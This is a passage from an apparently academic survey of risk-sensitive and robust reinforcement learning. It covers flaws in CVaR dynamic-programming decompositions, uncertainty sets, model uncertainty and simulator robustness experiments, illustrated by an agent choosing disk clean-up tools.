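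Marinacci considered the condition mild, but Grant and Kajii object that it excludes a useful family of preferences. In the terms used here, their main example adds ε times the worst possible outcome to (1 − ε) times CVaR. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.5, A scores 1.6 and B scores 4.3, so B again ranks higher, as the dominance argument requires.

Strzalecki also shows that the KL penalty behind entropic risk can produce Ellsberg's pattern when the decision maker applies it to unknown odds and uses the ordinary mean for known ones. If a designer treats A's failure rate as known and applies β = 0.1 only to B, A scores 7 and B scores 3.30. The same formula ranked B first when it was applied to both tools, so the preference for A comes entirely from the designer's decision about which odds to trust.

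### A planning algorithm with a changing risk level

Chow and colleagues also used the link between CVaR and model errors to design a planning algorithm. They added the current risk level, which always lies between 0 and 1, to the state instead of the running reward.

The level starts at α. When the adversary multiplies a transition's probability by some factor, the algorithm multiplies the level by the same factor. At level 1 the adversary has used up its budget, and the agent plans for the ordinary mean. More simply, the level at a state is the share of episodes passing through it that belong to the worst fraction α of all episodes.

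This bookkeeping comes from a formula that Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler proved for a fixed policy:

CVaR_α(Z) = min over ξ of Σ p(s′) ξ(s′) CVaR_αξ(s′)(Z given s′)

Here Z is the return and ξ(s′) is the adversary's factor for next state s′. No factor may exceed 1/α, and the altered probabilities must still add to 1. Chow and colleagues turned the formula into a Bellman equation by choosing the best action for each combination of state and risk level. They claimed the resulting algorithm finds a globally optimal policy for every α and every starting state at once, and they tested it on a grid with thousands of states.

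### A one-step counterexample

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, refuted the claim of optimality with a problem that has only one decision. (They thank Yinlam Chow for comments that inspired the work.)

The agent starts in state s₁ or s₂ with equal probability, and α is 0.5. In s₂ it receives a reward of 10. In s₁ it chooses between a safe action that gives a reward of 0 and a risky one that gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6.

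With the safe action, half of the episodes return 0 and half return 10, so the CVaR is 0. With the risky action, the worst half consists of all the losses of 50, with total probability 0.2, and enough rewards of 10 to make up the other 0.3. The CVaR is (0.2 × −50 + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. Choosing between the actions at random doesn't help, so the best achievable CVaR is 0.

In the algorithm, the adversary changes the probability of s₁ from 1/2 to some number z. This multiplies it by 2z, so the risk level in s₁ becomes 0.5 × 2z = z. The expected return for each action, after the adversary has also used what remains of its budget, is

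safe: 10 − 10z

risky: the larger of 10 − 60z and 90z − 50

| Altered probability of s₁ | Safe action | Risky action | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 6 | −14 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

In the real problem, the agent commits to a policy and the adversary then picks the z that is worst for that policy. The lowest value for the safe action is 0 and the lowest for the risky action is −14, so the agent should choose the safe action and get 0. The algorithm instead picks the better action for each z and then takes the minimum over z. It returns 4, which no policy can achieve.

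The error is an illegitimate swap of a maximum and a minimum:

max over policies of min over z ≤ min over z of max over policies

The two sides are equal only if the problem has a saddle point, meaning a policy and a z that are each the best reply to the other. Chow and colleagues assumed that one exists, but this problem has none. In effect, their algorithm lets the agent see how the adversary has changed the odds before choosing an action. If the adversary sets z to 1, the agent switches to the risky action and gets 40, so the adversary's best choice is 0.6. A finer grid of risk levels doesn't help, because 4 is already the exact solution to the problem in which the agent sees the adversary's choice, which is not the original problem.

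The formula still works for evaluating a fixed policy, because there is no maximum to swap. It correctly gives 0 for always choosing the safe action and −14 for always choosing the risky one. Hau and colleagues suspect that this is why researchers overlooked the error.

At z = 0.6 the two actions tie, so the algorithm might still happen to choose the safe one. A second example, with three actions in s₁, rules out a lucky choice. At α = 0.5, the algorithm computes a value of 100 and picks an action whose true CVaR is 0, while an action it never picks has a CVaR of 50. The following rewards reproduce these numbers if s₂ pays 200:

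| Action in s₁ | Reward | CVaR, α = 0.25 | CVaR, α = 0.5 | CVaR, α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 for certain | 0 | 0 | 67 |
| Moderate | −100 or 300, equally likely | −100 | 50 | 100 |
| Bold | −600 (25%) or 600 (75%) | −200 | 0 | 133 |

Hau and colleagues add that changing the rewards can make the loss arbitrarily large, and that the failure can occur at any α strictly between 0 and 1.

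### Conflicting risk levels

In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Mathieu Godbout and Audrey Durand look for the root cause by comparing two adversaries that face a policy whose actions depend on the risk level. One can reweight complete episodes, and its worst case is the true CVaR. The other can only change transitions step by step, and its worst case is the value the algorithm computes. Every step-by-step change amounts to a permitted reweighting of episodes, but some permitted reweightings do not correspond to any step-by-step change. The algorithm's value for a policy is therefore never below the policy's true CVaR, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is.

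The two values agree only if it is possible to assign risk levels that meet three conditions at once:

- Along every path, the level starts at α and ends at α times the factor by which the true worst case reweights that path.
- At every step, the next levels average out to the current one under the nominal probabilities.
- Every action on the path is the one the policy prescribes at the assigned level.

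In the three-action example with α = 0.5, the algorithm leaves the odds of the two states unchanged, so the level in s₁ stays at 0.5, where the cautious action ties for best. Suppose the policy takes that action. The worst half of the episodes are then exactly those that start in s₁, so the level there should be 1. But at level 1 the policy prescribes the bold action. No level satisfies both requirements, and the algorithm's value of 100 doesn't correspond to anything the agent can do. A policy that ignores the risk level always meets the last condition, which is why the formula evaluates such policies correctly.

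Godbout and Durand also proved that there may be no single policy of this kind that is optimal at every α. In the table above, the best action is cautious at α = 0.25, moderate at 0.5 and bold at 0.75. But the level in s₁ is 0.5 in all three cases, because exactly half of the episodes that start there belong to the worst fraction α. A policy that depends only on the state and the level would have to take three different actions at the same state and level. A better planning algorithm can't solve this problem, because the level doesn't carry enough information to determine the best action.

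They recommend training a policy for one chosen α, as running-reward methods already do. They still find the risk level useful in practice because it is bounded and a designer can divide it into the same steps in any task. They leave open how common the evaluation errors are and whether every policy has an accurate equivalent at a single α.

A designer can test the algorithm's policy by simulating it and comparing its CVaR with the value the algorithm computed. Apart from approximation errors, that value is never below the best achievable CVaR, so the policy is optimal if the two match. If the policy's CVaR is lower, a better policy could gain at most the difference. In the two-action example, the safe action has a CVaR of 0 and the algorithm's value is 4, so this limit is 4, even though no policy does better than the safe action.

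### Entropic value at risk and value at risk

Entropic value at risk, the measure that matches a KL set, has a similar problem. It can be written in terms of the entropic score:

EVaR_α(X) = max over β > 0 of { entropic score at β − (1/β) ln(1/α) }

The designer sets α, and the formula selects β. Unlike entropic risk with a fixed β, this measure is coherent.

In 2022 Ni and Lai proposed a way to track a changing risk level for this measure. Hau and colleagues showed that the method fails even when the agent has no choices to make. In their example, the reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability and α is 0.75. The KL radius is ln(1/0.75) ≈ 0.288, which lets the adversary reduce the probability of a reward of 1 to about 0.14, the correct value. Ni and Lai's formula gives 1/3, which is the CVaR.

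Their rule updates the level by a ratio of probabilities, as for CVaR. Since the level can't exceed 1, the adversary can't raise the probability of a reward of 0 above 0.5/0.75, or 2/3, under this rule. But the KL divergence for a whole episode is the divergence at the first step plus the average divergence at later steps, and here the adversary can use the entire budget at the first step. Hau and colleagues used this addition rule to derive a correct formula for evaluating a fixed policy, but the formula can't be used to choose the best policy, for the same reason as with CVaR.

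The approach does work for value at risk, which is the return at the edge of the worst fraction α of outcomes. To reach a target return with probability at least 1 − α, the agent can choose how to divide the permitted failure probability among the next states. It then maximises over both the division and the policy, and the order of the two maximisations makes no difference. An earlier method by Xiaocheng Li and colleagues was nearly right, but they mixed up two definitions of the edge. For a fair coin that pays 0 or 1, the edge at α = 0.5 could be either number. Value at risk is the higher one, but the objective Li and colleagues stated uses the lower.

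An exact algorithm is less useful if the risk measure it optimizes gives poor protection. Jia and colleagues recall the standard criticism that value at risk ignores the size of losses. In the two-action example with α = 0.25, value at risk is 10 for the risky action and 0 for the safe one, because the loss of 50 has a probability of only 20% and so falls below the 25% quantile. CVaR at the same level is −38 for the risky action and 0 for the safe one.

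### Which methods are affected

Several other papers relied on the faulty step. Hau and colleagues name Stanko and Macek's (2019) faster version of the algorithm, as well as work by Chapman and colleagues (2019) and by Ding and Feinberg (2022 and 2023). Rigter and colleagues (2021) extended the method, without proof, to agents that are uncertain about their model. Jin and colleagues (2019) applied it to planning the motion of automated vehicles among human-driven cars. The counterexamples refute the guarantee of optimality in such work, but they don't show that any particular vehicle planner chose badly.

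Methods that track the running reward, including two that Chow co-wrote, are unaffected because they use Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, which lets them maximise over both the policy and a target return. Iterated CVaR is also unaffected. Its adversary gets the same budget at every step, so the best action in a state does not depend on how the adversary changed the odds of getting there. Chow and colleagues' equivalence between static CVaR and a shared budget still holds, provided that the adversary has memory.

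## Analysis of states the model has never seen

Action D, the tool whose model contains no failure, has scored 10 under almost every objective so far. Whether a cautious objective can do better depends on what the agent is missing, and there are four cases.

| Case | Example | Risk-sensitive objective | Robust objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rarely visited state | Tool B, with 18 recorded uses | Uses the estimate as it stands | Lowers the score if the set is wider where data are scarce |
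| An unvisited state where a neural network extrapolates | A type of disk absent from the training data | Scores whatever distribution the network predicts | Helps only if the set is wide enough there |
| An outcome with probability zero | Tool D, if the model lists lost files as a state | No effect | No effect with ratio or KL sets, a penalty with some total-variation sets |
| An outcome missing from the state description | Lost backups, if the description has no entry for backups | No effect | No effect |

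Tool B raises the mildest of these problems. The model lists both of its outcomes, and the only doubt is about their probabilities.

In large problems, a neural network replaces the table of counts. A count of zero shows that there are no data, but a network returns a prediction for any input, even one unlike its training examples. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* describes how, when an agent learns a model from a fixed dataset and then plans inside it, the policy learns to exploit regions that the data do not cover, where the model is inaccurate.

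Suppose 100 unfamiliar actions are all worth 0, and the network's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5. The best-looking action will appear to be worth about 12.5, so an agent that picks the highest estimate picks the action with the largest overestimate. CVaR doesn't help if the network gets the shape of each distribution right and only misplaces its centre. If the shapes are all the same, CVaR lowers all 100 scores by the same amount, and the agent picks the same action.

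A robust objective needs a larger uncertainty set where the network is extrapolating, so the designer has to estimate how uncertain the network's predictions are. One common estimate is the disagreement among several networks trained on the same data. The thesis's own method, 1R2R, applies a risk measure to this disagreement. The estimate fails if the networks all make similar errors when they extrapolate.

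### Reweighting outcomes the model already allows

The adversaries that correspond to CVaR and exponential utility can only reweight the nominal probabilities, so an outcome with probability zero keeps probability zero. D therefore scores 10 at every α and β.

Raising the probability of failure from zero to a tiny value can greatly change a risk-sensitive score. If D fails once in a million uses, its entropic score at β = 1 drops from 10 to −6.2, yet no realistic amount of testing can distinguish such a tool from one that never fails. Its CVaR at α = 0.1 falls only to 9.9997.

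A designer can avoid exact zeros by giving every listed outcome a little probability, as the uniform prior did for B. But with a large β, the score then depends heavily on the probability chosen. At β = 1, each tenfold increase in a small failure probability lowers D's score by about 2.3, and there may be no evidence for choosing one value over another.

### A penalty for outcomes with probability zero

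A total-variation ball lets the adversary move up to a fraction ρ of the probability to any state on the model's list, including states to which the nominal model assigns zero probability. The adversary does the most damage by moving probability from the highest-value next states to the lowest-value state on the list.

Removing the best fraction ρ leaves the worst fraction 1 − ρ in place. The average value of those remaining outcomes is CVaR at level 1 − ρ, so they contribute 1 − ρ times that amount to the mean. The probability that the adversary moved contributes ρ times V_min. Together, they give

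worst case = ρ V_min + (1 − ρ) CVaR₁₋ρ(V)

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) proves the same identity for losses. The identity also follows from the formula that Chi and colleagues use for this set, which includes a cap c, because subtracting ρV_min from that formula leaves 1 − ρ times Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR.

The cleaning tool from an earlier example led to states worth 10, 4 and −20 with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With ρ = 0.1, the worst nine tenths of these outcomes have a mean of 5.33. The identity gives 0.1 × (−20) + 0.9 × 5.33 = 2.8, the same answer as moving the probability by hand.

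For D, the CVaR term uses only the nominal outcomes, so CVaR is 10 at every level. A possible failure can affect the score only through V_min. If the model includes lost files as a state worth −20, D's score is 10 − 30ρ, which falls to 1 at ρ = 0.3.

Some definitions of total variation remove this advantage by forbidding the adversary to use outcomes with zero nominal probability. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* notes that V_min then becomes the lowest value among outcomes with nonzero nominal probability. D's score returns to 10, while A and B keep the same scores because their models already include failure. Two programs that both use a total-variation set with ρ = 0.3 could therefore give D different scores, 1 or 10, depending on which definition they use.

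Even in the unrestricted version, the same ρ lowers every tool's score by 30ρ, so D stays ahead of A and B. The agent switches from D to asking a person only when ρ exceeds about 0.23. To rank D below A, the designer has to give D a larger ρ than A.

V_min can also penalise an action too heavily. Suppose the model covers a whole data centre and includes a fire worth −1,000. At ρ = 0.1, D's score becomes 0.1 × (−1,000) + 0.9 × 10 = −91, although clearing a disk has nothing to do with fires. Distance-based sets can prevent this. One type of Wasserstein set lets every outcome move by up to a distance r, and its worst case is the average of the lowest values within r of each outcome. D scores 10 if the fire and the lost files are both farther than r from a clean disk, and −20 if only the lost files are within r. The result therefore depends on how the designer measured distance.

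### When training never reaches the state

In a task with many steps, the agent has to learn the values of states, including V_min. It can't do so by trial and error if it never reaches the relevant state in the training environment. Lu, Zhong and colleagues proved in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024, revised July 2026) that this can make robust learning impossible.

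An example from the literature has a good state that gives a reward of 1 per step and a bad state that gives 0. The agent starts in the good state and never leaves it during training. In the bad state, one of two actions leads back to the good state with probability p, and the other with a lower probability q. The environment has two versions, which differ only in which action has the higher probability.

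The robust objective uses a total-variation ball, so under the worst-case model the agent moves from the good state to the bad one with probability ρ. Its actions in the bad state therefore affect its robust value. But the agent never visits that state in training, so it cannot learn from experience which version of the environment it is in.

In an example with three steps, p = 0.9, q = 0.3 and ρ = 0.1, the policy that would choose the better action in the bad state has a robust value of 2.79, and the other policy has a robust value of 2.73. The agent can only guess which policy is better, so it falls short by 0.03 per episode on average. The total shortfall is 30 after 1,000 episodes and 30,000 after a million.

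Regret is this accumulated shortfall, measured here in robust values rather than in the rewards received in training. The agent collects the full reward in every training episode whatever it would do in the bad state, so an ordinary training curve would show nothing wrong.

Lu and colleagues used a longer version of the task to show that every learning algorithm has regret of at least order ρHK in one of the two environments, where H is the number of steps per episode and K is the number of episodes. The algorithm's average regret per episode in that environment therefore does not shrink toward zero, as it would if the algorithm kept improving.

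Even if the bad state is reachable in principle, the agent may visit it too rarely to learn about it. If the good state leads to the bad one with probability 2⁻ᴴ, where H is the episode length, an agent with 30-step episodes makes the transition about once in a billion steps. This obstacle disappears if the agent can query a simulator at any state, or has past data that cover the states it might meet. Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found the same obstacle when several agents learn together. In *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction*, they constructed a task in which the regret of any algorithm grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

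### Assuming the worst state is worth zero

Lu and colleagues avoid the obstacle by assuming that the lowest robust value of any state is zero. Rewards are never negative in their setting, so this is the lowest value possible. It also means that no policy can guarantee any reward from the worst state. The term with V_min disappears from the identity, leaving

worst case = (1 − ρ) CVaR₁₋ρ(V)

The agent can estimate CVaR from training alone because it depends only on outcomes that occur during training. The adversary can still send the agent to the worst state, but the agent no longer has to learn that state's value or how to act in it.

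A failure state that gives no reward and that the agent can never leave satisfies the assumption. A zero-reward state with an exit can also satisfy it. If the only way out has probability ρ, the adversary can reduce that probability to zero, so the state's robust value is zero.

Destroying the only copy of a file fits the assumption reasonably well. If the episode ends there and the designer adds 20 to every outcome, failure scores 0 and success scores 30. At ρ = 0.3, D then scores 0.7 × 30 = 21, or 1 on the old scale. But if backups exist and the agent has to choose between two restore commands it has never tried, the task is much closer to the impossible example. So the assumption fits permanent harm better than harm that a skilled agent could repair.

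Under this assumption, Lu and colleagues give an algorithm that learns by trial and error. It estimates transition probabilities from counts, computes robust values, and adds a bonus to actions it has seldom tried. The agent is therefore optimistic about what it might discover in training and pessimistic about how the real environment might differ. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, for a small enough error ε it needs about

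min(H, 1/ρ) × H²SA / ε²

episodes to find a policy whose robust value is within ε of the best, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions.

The agent needs less data to learn when ρ is larger. In a 100-step task, the factor min(H, 1/ρ) is 100 without robustness and 10 at ρ = 0.1. The adversary can send the agent to the worst state with probability ρ at every step, so a good position lasts about 1/ρ steps on average, and the values of different states can't differ by more than that. The agent has less to learn because the objective places little weight on the distant future.

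They also show that the algorithm can learn with bounded-ratio sets, the kind that match iterated CVaR, if the discount factor is small enough. These sets contain no new outcomes, so they don't need the zero-value assumption. In these results, an agent can learn from training alone if its objective ignores outcomes that never occur in training, or if the designer has supplied the value of those outcomes.

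### Outcomes missing from the state description

Suppose D frees space by deleting backups, but the description of the disk records only free space and the current files. The description has no state in which the backups are gone, so no distribution over those states can give that outcome any probability. Changing α, β, ρ or the shape of the set makes no difference.

This is likely to happen in practice. Farhat and colleagues list subtle physical effects, unpredictable sensor noise, unmodelled dynamics and hidden environmental factors among the things simulators leave out. An ambiguity set can cover some of the effects these omissions have on transitions between listed states, but it cannot add a consequence the designer didn't describe.

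A catch-all state is a partial remedy. Lu and colleagues use one in a model of a shop's inventory. When unfilled orders exceed a threshold, the model enters a permanent failure state, which carries the maximum cost and represents exceptional conditions that the model doesn't describe. The adversary can then move probability to this state without the designer having to describe each kind of breakdown.

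The designer still has to choose the threshold and the cost. If the backups disappear while every recorded quantity looks normal, the agent never learns that it has entered the catch-all state. With the same ρ for every action, the possibility of entering that state again makes the agent warier of every action, not just D.

### Risk measures over beliefs about models

A belief assigns a probability to each possible model, so it can represent more doubt about one tool than another without a hard boundary around a set of models. A designer can apply a risk measure to such a belief in several ways.

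One way is to average the models' predictions and score the resulting distribution of returns. Under any risk measure, this gives a single use of B the same score as if its failure rate were known to be 5%.

A soft-robust objective instead calculates the expected return under each model and applies the risk measure to those expected returns. After 18 uses without a failure, the uniform prior gives a probability of (1 − x)¹⁹ that B's failure rate is above x. The worst 5% of models have failure rates above 14.6%, with an average of 18.9%, so their average expected return is 4.3. For A, the worst 5% of models have an average failure rate of about 12.1%, which gives a score of about 6.4, so the objective prefers A, the familiar script.

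*Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (Erick Delage and Shie Mannor, 2010) also deals with expected returns across models. Its percentile criterion selects the policy that maximizes the expected return the agent can guarantee with a chosen probability. At 95%, A scores about 6.5 and B about 5.6. Like value at risk, the criterion doesn't account for how bad the remaining 5% of models are, so B looks better here than under CVaR across models.

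Eriksson and Dimitrakakis use exponential utility for the same purpose. In the notation used here, their score is

−(1/β) ln E_models[exp(−β × expected return under the model)]

At β = 0.1, A scores 7.0 and B scores 8.4, so the agent still prefers B. A overtakes B only when β is above about 0.7. An agent averse to model uncertainty therefore chooses the familiar action only if its aversion is strong enough to outweigh B's better average.

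The experiments gave mixed results. In a small grid world, risk-averse and risk-neutral agents behaved almost identically, differing only slightly in the number of falls. In an option-pricing task, the CVaR agent and the agent with the weakest exponential risk aversion were overly cautious, while agents with stronger exponential risk aversion behaved much like an ordinary agent. This is surprising because stronger risk aversion should produce more caution, and it gives little evidence that the parameter controls caution as intended.

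They also concluded that risk-averse policies explore less. This is a drawback because an agent reduces its uncertainty about the model by exploring.

Han and colleagues' income example, described earlier, uses a risk measure at both levels. For the clean-up tools, suppose the agent calculates CVaR at α = 0.5 under each model and then averages the worst 5% of the results. A scores 2.7 and B scores −1.3. If the agent instead calculates CVaR at α = 0.5 on the averaged predictions, A scores about 4 and B about 7, so the second risk measure reverses the ranking.

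In longer tasks, Han and colleagues reapply both measures at every step. This makes planning easier, but the agent no longer treats the model as one fixed unknown. If B has a hidden fault, it affects every disk, and a score that starts afresh at each step doesn't reflect that link between the disks.

### From one use to many

Averaging over models removes the distinction between a known and an uncertain failure rate for a single use, but not necessarily for repeated uses. If the rate is uncertain and B fails on the first disk, a high failure rate becomes more likely, and so does a failure on the second. Each use fails 5% of the time whether the rate is known or uncertain, but the probability that both fail is 0.25% if it is known and 0.48% if it is uncertain.

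The following table gives static CVaR at α = 0.05, divided by the number of disks. The agent commits to one tool for the whole job, and the tool's failure rate stays the same.

| Number of disks | B, rate known to be 5% | B, uncertain rate | A, uncertain rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 7.0 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Very many | 8.5 | 4.3 | 6.4 |

For one disk, the score doesn't depend on whether B's rate is known. After ten disks the difference is clear, but the agent still prefers B to A. The two tools are about level at 30 disks, and A is ahead at 100. Over a very long job, only uncertainty about the model remains, and the scores approach the soft-robust values of 4.3 and 6.4.

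A soft-robust agent therefore treats one disk as if it were thousands. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* similarly argues that robust objectives based on the expected return under each model suit a policy that will run many times, because the variation between runs averages out. These objectives reflect little of the risk of a bad result in any one run.

In *RASR*, Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022) study agents that are averse to both chance and model uncertainty. They assume that the environment draws a new model independently at every step, which removes the connection between uses of the model. They prove that under this assumption, maximising entropic risk is the same as averaging the transition probabilities and then maximising entropic risk under the averaged model.

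For two uses of B at β = 0.1, an agent that assumes the failure rate is redrawn each time scores the total at 6.60, the same as if the rate were known. If the rate is unknown but fixed, the score is 4.65. Hau and colleagues chose the model with a changing rate because it is easier to optimise, and expected their results to help with fixed models later. A tool with a consistent bug is closer to the fixed case.

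### Caution for an agent that learns as it acts

The agents in the table commit to one tool, but a better agent would switch tools after several failures. Bayes-adaptive planning allows this by adding the history of observations to the state, so the agent can plan for how each result would change its belief. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) applies static CVaR to the total return in this larger problem.

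They showed that the resulting adversary has one budget for two kinds of change. It can make bad models more likely in the agent's prior belief, and it can make bad transitions more likely within each model. If δ is its factor for a model and ξ₁, ξ₂ and so on are its factors for the transitions along a path, then

δ × ξ₁ × ξ₂ × … × ξ_H ≤ 1/α

for every model and every path.

For a single use of B at α = 0.05, the adversary divides its budget of 20 between the prior over models and the outcomes within each model. It multiplies the prior probability of each failure rate p by 20p, which raises the average rate from 5% to 9.5%. Within each model it then multiplies the failure probability by 1/p, making failure certain. The two factors multiply to 20 for every p. Over a very long job, the adversary instead uses the whole budget on the prior, making the worst 5% of models 20 times as likely and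 ruling out the rest, so B scores 4.3 per disk.

The result extends Chow and colleagues' theorem and needs the same correction, which is to let the adversary remember the path. The planning method also has the same flaw as their algorithm, so it can produce a suboptimal policy.

Those errors don't invalidate the experimental scores, which Rigter and colleagues measured directly over 2,000 simulated episodes. In one test, the agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet up to 10 units in each of six rounds. It doesn't know its chance of winning, but the mean of its prior belief is 10/11, or about 91%.

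At α = 0.03, a CVaR agent that planned with the average chance of winning scored 0.00, because it lost everything in the worst 3% of episodes. The Bayes-adaptive agent scored 9.98, and an agent that never bets keeps its 10. An agent that uses only the average underestimates the risk of a losing streak. If the chance of winning were known to be 91%, the probability of six straight losses would be one in 1.8 million. Under the prior belief, it is about one in 54, because a few of the possible games are almost impossible to win.

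The advantage depended on the level of caution. At α = 0.2, the Bayes-adaptive agent scored 20.1 and the agent that used the average scored 19.3, a difference smaller than the standard error of either score. In a driving task with uncertain travel times, the Bayes-adaptive agent beat the averaging agent at both levels, 23.5 to 20.7 at α = 0.03 and 27.8 to 20.4 at α = 0.2.

In every test episode, Rigter and colleagues drew the true environment from the same distribution that the agent used as its prior. Their good results therefore show that the method handles uncertainty when the prior is correct, but not how it would perform in an environment outside the prior.

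CVaR's limitation thus also applies to the distribution over models. The adversary can increase the probability of an unlikely model, but not of a model with zero prior probability. If D never fails under any model in the belief, it still scores 10.

Suppose instead that the designer gives a probability of 10% to a second model in which D fails half the time. D's average failure probability becomes 5%, so its expected return drops to 8.5, the same as B's. D's average expected return under the worst 5% of models is −5, well below A's 6.4. This agent has a reason to prefer the familiar script, but it can also test the second model by trying D on three disks whose files exist elsewhere. If D doesn't fail on any of them, the probability of the second model falls from 10% to 1.4%.

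## Simulator experiments with changed dynamics and unfamiliar situations

The equivalence theorems cover only environments that the matching adversary could have produced. A cautious policy may still do well in others, since keeping clear of obstacles helps on many maps. To test this, researchers train an agent in a simulator, change the environment, and count the failures. The best-known experiments date from 2015 to 2022 and use small neural networks and simple tasks, so they are better evidence about the objectives than about what current systems can do.

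### A map with its obstacles moved

In 2015, Chow and colleagues tested their CVaR planner on a 64-by-53 grid with 80 obstacles. A simulated vehicle started 48 squares from its destination. Each move carried a penalty of 1, and hitting an obstacle carried a penalty of 40 and ended the run. The vehicle slipped to a random neighbouring square with probability 0.05.

A risk-neutral policy (α = 1) and a CVaR policy (α = 0.11) were both planned on the correct map. Each policy then ran 20 times on each of 20 altered maps, in which each obstacle had an even chance of moving one square in a random direction. The risk-neutral policy failed in more than 120 of its 400 runs, and the CVaR policy failed in 5. The average cost of successful runs was 18.137 for the risk-neutral policy and 18.878 for the CVaR policy.

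The detour was longer than the 4% difference in cost suggests. A trip of about 48 moves can have a cost below 20 only if the figures include the discount factor of 0.95. Without the discount, the cautious route was about ten moves longer, or roughly a fifth. For most vehicles, that detour would still be worth taking to cut the failure rate from 30% to about 1%.

Because of discounting, the risk-neutral objective also penalized collisions near the end of the trip only lightly. A collision after 40 moves brings the total cost to about 22.6, only 4.4 more than the average for a successful run. A heavier collision penalty might have narrowed the gap without any risk measure.

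The moved obstacles also resemble the noise that the planner already allowed for. An obstacle that moves one square toward the vehicle has much the same effect as a vehicle that slips one square toward the obstacle, so a route with enough room for a slip also has enough room for a moved obstacle. The equivalence between CVaR and model errors does not strictly cover this test, because the planner's map gave zero probability to a collision in a square marked as free. The CVaR policy succeeded because it stayed well away from obstacles. A new obstacle in open ground would have been a harder test.

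### Varying the body of a simulated robot

A designer who knows which physical quantities are uncertain can vary them during training. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) varied the torso mass, ground friction, foot-joint damping and joint inertia of a one-legged hopping robot simulation in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator. The torso mass, for example, had a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5, with limits at 3 and 9.

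In each round of training, the algorithm draws 240 robots from this distribution and runs one episode with each. It keeps the worst fraction ε of the episodes and adjusts the policy to do better on those. A low ε made learning unstable when used from the start, because it left too few good episodes to learn from. Training therefore used all the episodes for the first 100 rounds and the chosen ε for the next 100.

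The stated objective is the average expected return under the worst fraction of models, which is a soft-robust objective. But with a single episode per robot, the algorithm can't separate low returns caused by a bad model from those caused by chance, so in practice it optimises something closer to CVaR over all episodes. The difference is probably small here, because the trained policy's return varied little between episodes on the same robot.

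Rajeswaran and colleagues tested the policies on a grid of different robots:

| Training | Mean return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One robot with average parameters | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 |
| Varied robots, ε = 1 | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| Varied robots, ε = 0.5 | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
| Varied robots, ε = 0.1 | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
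| Varied robots, ε = 0.05 | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

Variety alone nearly doubled the mean return. Risk aversion at ε = 0.1 then lowered the mean by 5% and more than doubled the 10th percentile. A return of about 2,500 means the robot hopped forward for the whole episode without falling, so at ε = 0.1 it stayed up in at least 90% of tests. At ε = 1, its return fell below that level in more than a quarter of tests. But the benefit did not grow steadily with caution. At ε = 0.5, the policy did worse than the risk-neutral one on every measure in the table.

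In another test, every training robot had a mass of 6, and only friction, damping and inertia varied. The policy still coped with a broad range of masses, though not as broad as when mass had varied too. The theory doesn't cover this result, because any mass other than 6 had zero probability in training. The policy's tolerance may be because changes in the other three quantities disturb the robot's balance in some of the same ways as a change in mass. However, the comparison was with a policy trained on one robot, so it doesn't separate the effect of risk aversion from that of variety in the training robots.

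Rajeswaran and colleagues also gave the true robot parameters far from the initial distribution and updated the distribution from the robot's behaviour. The return passed 2,500 after five episodes on the true robot, and the policy was good after eleven. Ordinary training from scratch would have needed more than 20,000 episodes to reach the same level. Only mass and friction were uncertain, and the designers had included both in the distribution. This kind of update can't reveal a quantity that the designers left out.

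### An opponent instead of a list of parameters

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) considered it infeasible to list every way a simulator might differ from reality, so in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* they represented modelling errors as extra forces. High friction, for instance, acts like a force at the point of contact that opposes the motion. Their method, RARL, trains a second agent to push the robot at chosen points, such as the hopper's foot. The second agent's reward is the negative of the robot's. The two agents take turns learning, with one policy held fixed while the other improves.

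Pinto and colleagues motivate the method as a way to optimise CVaR across models, with the opponent's maximum force in place of α. The analogy is loose. The simulated physics is deterministic, so a push leads to a next state that would otherwise have zero probability, and an adversary that reweights outcomes could not produce that state. The opponent is more like the Wasserstein adversary, which moves probability to nearby outcomes. No formula converts a force limit into a value of α, and an opponent that is too strong makes learning unstable or the task impossible.

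"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" trained 50 policies for each task. Without any disturbance, the best policy trained against an opponent that pushed the robot scored 5,444 on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, compared with 5,093 for ordinary training. On a walking robot it scored 5,854, compared with 5,418. On a hopper and a swimmer it scored lower than ordinary training, by about 1% or less. Robust training usually lowers the score under the nominal model, so the higher scores probably mean that ordinary training had not found the best policy and that the pushes helped the robot explore.

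Pinto and colleagues then changed the mass of the robots and the friction of the ground. The policies trained against an opponent kept more of their reward for most combinations of mass and friction. This looks like good evidence that training with forces also prepares policies for other errors, though later work gives reasons for doubt. *Robust Predictable Control* (2021) used much larger changes in mass and friction than an earlier study had, because standard reinforcement learning already coped with the smaller ones.

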